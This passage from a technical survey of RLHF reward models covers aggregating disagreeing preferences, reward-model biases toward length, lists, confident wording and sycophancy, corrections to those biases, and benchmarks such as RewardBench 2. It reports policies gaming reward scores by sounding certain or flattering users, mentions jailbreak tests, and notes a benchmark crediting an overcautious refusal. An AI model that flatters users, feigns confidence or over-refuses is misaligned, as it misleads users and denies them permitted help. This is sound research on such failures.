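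No change to the loss function can fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons with hidden context can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data. Developers need other information, such as ratings of how much people care or a record of who made each choice.

### Noise, values and missing context

Disagreement does less damage when it is only noise. If each answer's utility varies around its average by independent random amounts drawn from the same distribution, then under mild conditions the pooled fit ranks the answers by average utility. Careless clicking of this sort narrows the gaps between the scores but doesn't change their order.

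Even one person's ratings can be inconsistent. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images twice, six months apart. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of the changed ratings moved by a single step, and some probably changed because the annotator had learned to notice more errors. This was one person judging images, so it is weak evidence of how noisy judgements of text are.

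Differences in values do not average out in the same way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. Asking more annotators would measure the split more accurately, but developers would still have to decide what to do about it.

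In other cases people disagree because the prompt leaves something out. A software engineer and a beginner may want different explanations of the same error, and each would probably accept the other's choice if the prompt mentioned the reader's experience. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Either date can be right, depending on how the question is read. More context in the prompt, or a clarifying question from the model, would remove most of this disagreement.

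Ordinary preference data rarely let developers tell these causes of disagreement apart. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, had three annotators for each post. A two-to-one split might mean that one annotator had a different view of what is hateful, or that they misread the post. Many datasets also publish only the combined label. HelpSteer2 was originally released with average scores, but a later version includes each annotator's ratings, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels.

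### Measuring disagreement

Two large datasets record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about their values or a controversial subject. They rated answers from up to four models on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

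They mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model's values should match the user's, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models also depended on who did the rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when people compared it with three others, compared with 25% if they had picked at random.

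That 45% is not a direct measure of conflicts of values, because the same model writes better answers to some prompts than to others and people use a slider inconsistently. Kirk and colleagues got a more direct measure by looking for groups of nearly identical prompts from different people. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when the question was the same.

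Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. Three answers differed in the values they expressed, for example more traditional or more secular. People's choices varied widely within every country, and these value scales explained little of the difference between countries. A separate reward model for each country would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

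The team then asked 21 language models the same questions. The models' English answers were nearly all secular and leaned towards self-expression over security, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The real mismatch may be smaller, because the main analysis left out every case where someone chose the fourth answer, an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model. The 41% figure also relies on GPT-4o to classify the models' answers, and GPT-4o was 80–91% accurate on examples with known labels.

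This uniformity limits what preference data can contain, since annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. In a test on PRISM's prompts, fine-tuning on the usual samples hardly moved a policy towards any chosen set of values, while fine-tuning on the more varied answers gave win rates of around 70–90% against the original model. The same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the test is better evidence of what the policy could learn from the data than of whether people would like the outcome.

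They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how opinions differ on a single question. In PRISM, each prompt has only one annotator.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, without making them choose a favourite. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so a procedure that keeps only the winner would discard an answer that most people accepted. A reward model still gives the runner-up a score, though, and a policy with a strong KL penalty would still produce it. Participants accepted 65% of answers overall, and if every person had the same 65% chance of accepting every answer, about 80%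 of prompts would have at least two answers with majority support. The study is therefore good evidence that people often accept several answers but weak evidence that different groups accept different ones.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

One response is to keep a single reward model but have it report how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of utilities for each answer. In one version, the model gives answer A a mean μ_A and a standard deviation s_A, and

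P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values.

They tested the method on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. For each reward model they calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the text explains. With the normal distribution, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method thus detected the conflict without a record of which rule the annotators had followed.

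Developers can use the spread to score answers cautiously, for example by taking the 1st percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.3, below an answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which scores 0.03. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of the prompts. The version with a list of utility values preferred the harmful answer on 32% with the mean and 13% with the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These figures describe the reward models' rankings, not the behaviour of a trained policy.

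Cautious scoring penalises some answers that a minority needs. The Pell Grant advice has a wide spread because a few students value it very highly, and with a normal distribution that spread lowers its score. The method also can't identify who disagrees. Its formula treats the utilities of A and B as independent, even though the same person judges both.

A related method accounts for differences in how strongly people prefer one answer to another, but not in which answer they prefer. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed β in the DPO loss with a distribution learned from the data. They report an improvement of 11.2 points in overall performance for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and better average results across demographic groups in PRISM. However, β is always positive, so the method cannot represent the two groups in the 60/40 example, which want opposite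 things.

### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

Developers who know which group each annotator belongs to can train a separate reward model for each group. In the 60/40 example, this would recover the gap of 2 in favour of A and the gap of 6 in favour of B. When the groups are unknown, developers can try to infer them with a model. The method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user and makes both the reward model and the policy depend on it.

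Training a separate reward model for each person gives up the advantage of pooling data. The median PRISM participant provided 19 comparisons and the median Community Alignment annotator 67, far too few to train a reward model from scratch. A personal reward model therefore has to rely mostly on other people's data.

Separate rewards also leave open how to balance the groups' preferences when everyone must get the same policy. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) presents a method for finding policies that can't be changed to benefit one group without harming another. In the 60/40 example, this criterion rules out nothing, because any shift between A and B helps one group at the other's expense.

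Another option, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF, is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Suppose each group gets zero from the answer it likes less. If the policy writes A with probability p, the larger group's expected reward is 2p and the smaller group's is 6(1 − p). The lower of the two is highest at p = 0.75, where both equal 1.5.

| Approach | Result in the 60/40 example | What it needs besides pooled choices |
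|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry reward | A, by 0.12 | Nothing |
| Average utility | B, by 1.2 | Group labels and a common unit |
| Separate reward for each group | A for the larger group, B for the smaller | Each user's group |
| Worst-off group | A 75% of the time, B 25% | Group labels, a common unit and a common zero |

The common zero is a serious difficulty because preference pairs do not supply one, so developers have to choose it. If each group's two rewards instead average zero, the larger group gets 1 from A and −1 from B, the smaller group gets −3 from A and 3 from B, and the best policy writes A half the time. A small group can also make the result much worse for everyone else, and noisy or dishonest labels from that group would have a lot of influence.

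### Personal rewards or a shared standard

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who matches no real person. Someone who differs from the majority on formality, detail and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. She also draws on Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not apply directly to RLHF, but concludes that every way of combining preferences involves a judgement about values.

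The argument for personalisation is strongest for style. If one user prefers equations and another prefers analogies, each can have what they want without affecting the other. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. To the objection that personalisation needs too much computing power, she replies that each user's preferences can be stored in a small add-on, and that thousands of these can run on a single graphics processor. For users with little data, she proposes methods that adapt from a few examples and choose informative questions to ask. These may work for tone or level of detail, but a handful of choices reveals much less about what someone wants in an unfamiliar situation.

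Privacy is a harder problem. A personal reward model needs a record of someone's choices, and even choices about style and content can reveal their politics, health or finances. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data and letting users inspect, correct and delete their profiles.

A shared reward model also makes a developer easier to hold to account, because an auditor can test one model more thoroughly than millions of personal ones. It offers some protection against flattery too. If people reward answers that agree with them, pooling their ratings partly cancels the effect, because people with opposite opinions reward opposite answers. A policy trained on a personal reward model lacks this protection and can learn to tell each user what they already believe, which might discourage people from changing their minds over time.

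Gârbacea takes these risks of personal rewards seriously but calls them manageable, and she supports this with proposed safeguards rather than tests of them. She also argues that shared models have a similar fault because they push everyone towards the same opinions. She cites an experiment in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This result is a reason to worry about current models, but it does not isolate pooled rewards as the cause.

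She proposes personalising within limits. Tone, format and level of detail would vary freely, value-laden subjects would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety would be the same for everyone. This division is sensible, but someone still has to decide where each question belongs, and people will disagree about that too. The date of Malaysia's independence, for example, has two correct answers, even though it looks like a plain fact that every user should get in the same form. A reward model trained to favour a single date would mark down a correct answer, while one that favoured an explanation of both dates could serve everyone without any information about them.

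## What does the score reward besides quality?

A reward model learns which answers people chose, but not why. If the chosen answers contain bulleted lists more often than the rejected ones, training can raise the score of any answer with a list, even if nobody asked for lists.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset, a mixture of about 80,000 pairs used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model given only this feature would score the answer with the list higher by log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. Training a policy against that score with a small KL penalty coefficient β would magnify even this modest bonus.

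A real reward model's score also depends on content, so its bonus for lists may be smaller. But when the better answers usually come as lists, a list becomes the same kind of shortcut as fluent prose. Nemotron-Cascade's reversed pairs were designed to block the fluent-prose shortcut.

Singhal and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Long Way to Go* that preference labels correlate with response length. Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that reward models often score an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one. This tendency, called sycophancy, became a public problem in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o.

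### Changing one feature at a time

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and score doesn't show how much length itself adds. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They made the pairs as follows:

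1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by using more technical terms.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out again.
4. The reward model scores the two rewritten versions.

Because both versions are rewrites, any general effect of rewriting should largely cancel out. The team made 100 pairs for each feature and had three people judge each pair. They then tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data.

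| Feature | How often reward models preferred the version with more of it | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The preference for structure is the strongest in the table, but it is also the closest to what people wanted. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on about 13% of the structure pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The mismatch on jargon arose because most people disliked it, while the reward models showed almost no preference either way.

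A strong preference for a feature is therefore not a bias in itself. Someone who asks for instructions may well want a numbered list, and someone learning a subject may want a longer explanation. The judges in this study were mostly paid participants in the United States and Britain who read answers to other people's one-sentence questions, so their dislike of longer versions may not hold for users with harder questions of their own. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three judges made the same choice on only about one in six of the length pairs, so some of the apparent error comes from noise in the human votes. Three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge.

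Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, and these preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people did. A reward model trained on AI-labelled preferences could therefore learn to favour agreement more than human annotators do.

### From the training data to the score, and back

The same study looked for the source of these preferences in the Skywork data. The imbalance was smaller for jargon than for lists. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified such differences. On the counterfactual pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

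This explanation fits structure and jargon best, since the paper reports that both were more common among the chosen answers. But the team did not train a reward model on data without this imbalance, so the evidence is only correlational.

They tested whether new data could weaken the preferences. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in RewardBench scores.

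Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so there may have been no improvement. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, though these changes were also within the margin of error. A real rise is plausible for structure, because the reward models had matched people's liking for lists before the new pairs trained them to prefer responses without lists. Developers who use this method need to check what people prefer before deciding which features to train against.

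### Length and confidence in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now curate their data to prevent it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this has worked by examining three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

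The length test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, then expanded the correct solution from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model should prefer both the original and expanded versions of the correct solution to the incorrect one. The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction described below.

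| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats incorrect one | Long correct solution beats incorrect one | Long solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

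The old reward model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it strongly favoured long solutions. The four newer models had the opposite problem of favouring short ones. A correct but padded solution may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer.

Fein and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove length bias can overcorrect. Their other results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the task. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the same four reward models still gave higher scores to longer answers (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). Longer answers may simply be better on that benchmark, so neither test fully describes the bias.

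All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers from four sets of questions. The correct answers then outscored incorrect ones 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The reward models usually penalised doubt in wrong answers too, where it is appropriate. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Skywork Llama model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4% of the time. Training a policy against such a score pushes it towards sounding certain whether or not it is right.

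### Removing a bias without retraining

Fein and colleagues' correction works on h, the list of numbers from which the reward model's final layer calculates the score. It has three steps:

1. Collect examples with the unwanted feature and matching examples without it, such as long and concise solutions to the same problems.
2. Average h over each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, p, that represents the feature.
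3. For every new answer, replace h with h − α(p · h)p before calculating the score.

Setting α = 1 removes everything h contains along the direction p. The score changes by −α(p · h)(w · p), where w is the list of weights in the final layer. This change is large only if the feature is strong in the answer and the score depends on that direction.

The method reduced the length problem in most of the reward models and cut the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. Before the correction, the Skywork Llama model almost always preferred direct wording, whether or not it had ranked the MMLU question correctly. Afterwards, it preferred direct wording on 65% of the questions it had ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those it had got wrong. The model apparently contained some information about when confidence was justified, but its general preference for confident wording had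 masked it.

Too strong a correction can make a reward model worse. In another test, the team added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the level the reward model preferred correlated with correctness. The full-strength correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one based on Llama. A half-strength correction left the Llama model's result almost unchanged.

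The length and hedging corrections had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the hedging correction. The length correction raised best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected scores, so these results don't show how the method performs under reinforcement learning.

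### Sycophancy and model style

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions whose answers each reward model could rank correctly, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The share of cases in which the wrong answer then scored higher ranged from 24% for the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B to 63% for the old DeBERTa model.

The same kind of correction reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions in many cases, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones. On BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, it lowered the Qwen 8B reward model's rate of agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its rate of agreement with correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. Subtracting a single direction can't separate deference to a mistake from sensible use of a hint. The reward model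 therefore loses information, because a user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer.

The reward models' scores also varied with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the team calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under that model, compared with the median for the other nine, and correlated the results with the scores. The correlations, some positive and some negative, were weak on average, at around 0.1 in absolute size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

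A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks the answers. Style may not have caused the differences, because some language models may write better answers as well as more recognisable ones. But if style does affect the score, a policy could gain reward by imitating the favoured model's phrasing. Fein and colleagues expect a simple correction to fail because style is closely tied to content.

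### Values inherited from the base model

Such biases can also come from pretraining, because a reward model starts out as a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what reward models keep from that stage in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They built on a method that scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every token finds the true highest and lowest scores without sampling answers from a policy.

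In earlier work with this method, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the best. They used a psychological dictionary that groups words into agency, which covers individual goals (such as "freedom" and "success"), and communion, which covers relationships (such as "love" and "friendship"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for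 the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

The difference existed before preference training. The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words. Christian and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned versions by adapting the log-ratio of two policies that serves as an implicit reward in DPO. In all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, this measure favoured "Freedom" over "Love" on the Llama side.

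Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using the same settings and data for both. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same until the end. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data narrowed the final gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference.

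Even that amount did not always close the gap. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves some of the language model's original behaviour, which may have helped the difference persist.

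For comparison, the mixture behind Nemotron-Cascade's reward model has 82,000 pairs. The threshold may not carry over, because Christian and colleagues used models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights in each. They also did not train policies against the reward models, and one-word answers leave out most of what people ask a language model to write. Still, preference pairs about code or mathematics should do little to change how a reward model ranks love and freedom. The base model's tendencies are likely to last longest on subjects the preference mixture barely covers.

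### When correcting one bias brings out another

Most corrections target one feature at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can shift the optimisation towards other features correlated with the first. They also criticise the correction from *One Bias After Another*, an earlier paper that three of them worked on.

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of training a value function. To discourage long answers, they replaced the reward with

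r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens in y) / 100.

They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

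The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate, although its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone was not responsible.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model's score is L + C + Q, where L is length, C is confidence and Q is quality, and suppose that these three features follow a joint normal distribution in the starting policy's answers. Training with the KL penalty then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing L from the score changes the outcome by

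−cov(L, C) / β for confidence and −cov(L, Q) / β for quality.

If the starting policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, removing the reward for length makes the trained policy more confident. If its longer answers also tend to be better, quality falls. Both effects depend on how length covaries with confidence and quality in that policy's own answers, which can't be measured on a benchmark made of other models' answers.

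Lamparth and colleagues formally prove that no test using only a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof relies on the benchmark answers differing from the starting policy's own. If the answers come from the starting policy and β is known, developers can in principle reweight them to estimate the effect of training, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

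The paper also retested a length correction that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. Across a whole set of prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. Three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. In a best-of-N test on mathematics problems, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model. These results show that a correction can fail unnoticed if it is checked only across prompts. The team did not measure whether other features changed, so the results are not evidence of substitution.

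A survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained policy improved but did not test for other unwanted changes. Many of the corrections may still work well.

The results of the training experiment have other possible explanations too. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may have been less accurate because they left less room to recall facts or reason. Hedges also take up tokens, so the length penalty could have discouraged them directly, even without the reward model's bias towards confidence. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores do not depend on confidence would help to separate these explanations. The team also found no significant change in sycophancy, although answers siding with the user tended to be shorter in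 their separate study of eight language models, so correlated features do not always replace one another.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, using best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning. Developers should then measure length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Even if they find no problems, the result covers only the features they measured.

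## How is a reward model's accuracy measured?

The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test items on which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. In the simplest test, each item is a preference pair, and the model gets it right if r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected). Random scores would get 50% of pairs right. Other tests put one correct answer among several wrong ones and count the item as right only if the correct answer outscores all the others. With four answers per item, random scores would get 25% right.

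Accuracy on pairs is not directly comparable with accuracy on sets of four answers. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but every score contains independent, normally distributed noise. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly will then pick the right answer out of four only about 78% of the time, because any of the three wrong answers can outscore the right one.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

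The easiest test is to set aside some pairs from the preference mixture, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out pairs. This shows whether the reward model has only memorised its training pairs. It is weak evidence of accuracy on new prompts, because the held-out pairs come from the same prompts, language models and annotators, and contain the same shortcuts. In the older Skywork mixture, for example, a reward model that always gave the higher score to an answer with a list would be right on 65.5% of the held-out pairs in which only one answer had a list.

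When Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, they tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of annotators it wasn't trained on. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained on the choices of four groups and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators who had supplied training data and only about three points lower, at 69.6%, for those who had not, but the prompts and answers still came from the same pool.

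### Annotator agreement as a ceiling

No reward model can match every label if annotators contradict each other. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach may be above the annotators' agreement rate.

The same rate of agreement between annotators can correspond to different limits on a reward model's accuracy. Suppose that on every pair a share q of annotators chooses the more popular answer. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is about 0.726 when q is 0.836. A reward model that always ranked the popular answer first would match 83.6% of individual labels, the highest accuracy possible. Suppose instead that annotators are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the other 55%. They still agree about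 73% of the time, but the highest possible accuracy is also about 73%. InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4%, could therefore have been almost at the limit or about 11 points below it.

The same uncertainty applies to votes from Arena. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched 67.7% of these votes and their reward model based on Qwen3-8B matched 70.6%. Disagreement between voters must account for some of the remaining 30%. Many benchmarks therefore use items with one objectively correct answer. This raises the highest achievable accuracy towards 100%, but it leaves out most questions of taste.

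### From pairs to best-of-N

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, tested reward models across several skills at once. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The items cover ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and some pairs differ only in a small, checkable fault such as a bug or a wrong fact. Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement listed the five best models at launch, and three of them were policies trained with DPO, judged by their implicit scores. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI.)

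A reward model can score highly on such pairs and still prefer answers for their style. RM-Bench, published in October 2024, reuses RewardBench's pool of prompts but gives each correct and each incorrect answer in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Each prompt therefore has nine comparisons, the hardest of which is between a short correct answer and a detailed, formatted wrong one. When style favoured the wrong answer, leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

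reWordBench (2025) tests whether a reward model's choice survives changes that should not matter, such as a paraphrase or a few typos. Accuracy often fell substantially, sometimes to below chance. A reward model with this weakness may have learned the wording of familiar benchmark items, and a policy in training will produce plenty of unfamiliar wording.

Two other benchmarks from October 2024 were designed to test reward models in a way closer to how developers use them. During training, a reward model has to recognise good answers among many, not just choose the better of two. One of the benchmarks, RMB, therefore adds items in which the reward model must score the best answer above several others. Its prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, but its preference labels come from a language model and share that model's biases.

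The other benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs with votes from Arena, in more than 121 languages. The other has 2,555 prompts from established tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following, with 32 sampled answers to each. Because a program can check those answers, researchers can simulate best-of-N by taking the answer the reward model scores highest and checking whether it is correct.

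PPE also measures whether a reward model can rank whole language models in the same order as voters. This is easier in one respect, because errors on single answers can cancel out over thousands of prompts. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests using accuracy when the goal is to train a policy and the correlation between rankings when the goal is to compare finished models.

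### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with four answers, one of which is correct.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes the chosen answer right | How the team checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
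| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that the guidelines say to decline | GPT-4o applied written criteria, followed by a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked | The team checked the method, but not every item |
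| Ties | 102 | Several answers are equally correct | Manual check |

Several of these choices prevent a reward model from succeeding for the wrong reason. In the instruction-following domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise the answer that obeyed the constraint might also be the worst written, and it would be unclear which answer should win. Across the benchmark, the answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. In a separate test on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. A benchmark made mostly of one model's answers would therefore favour reward models built on the same family.

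The factuality labels are less reliable. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Some of the discarded items were probably hard rather than mislabelled, and a mistake that both models make would remain in the benchmark. More than half of the items contain errors that a language model was asked to introduce. Reward models found these easier to spot than the errors language models make naturally, so the domain probably makes reward models look better at detecting mistakes than they are.

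In the safety domain, the chosen answer is always at least a partial refusal, and the three wrong answers always comply. A reward model that simply favoured refusals would therefore score very well, and the domain has no harmless requests that would reveal this bias. The team left out the most contested categories of request, but some of the remaining labels are debatable. In one published example, the answer labelled correct is a refusal to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun.

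The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The Ties domain has fewer prompts than the factuality domain, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a factuality prompt.

### A worked example from the Ties domain

One Ties prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow." Red, green and violet are all correct, and a reward model has no good reason to prefer one of them strongly. The score for this domain combines two requirements:

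1. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
2. The margin between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

Here is how three reward models might score four answers, with "brown" as the wrong one. The numbers are invented.

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Gap among correct answers | Margin over brown | Requirements met |
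|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Both |
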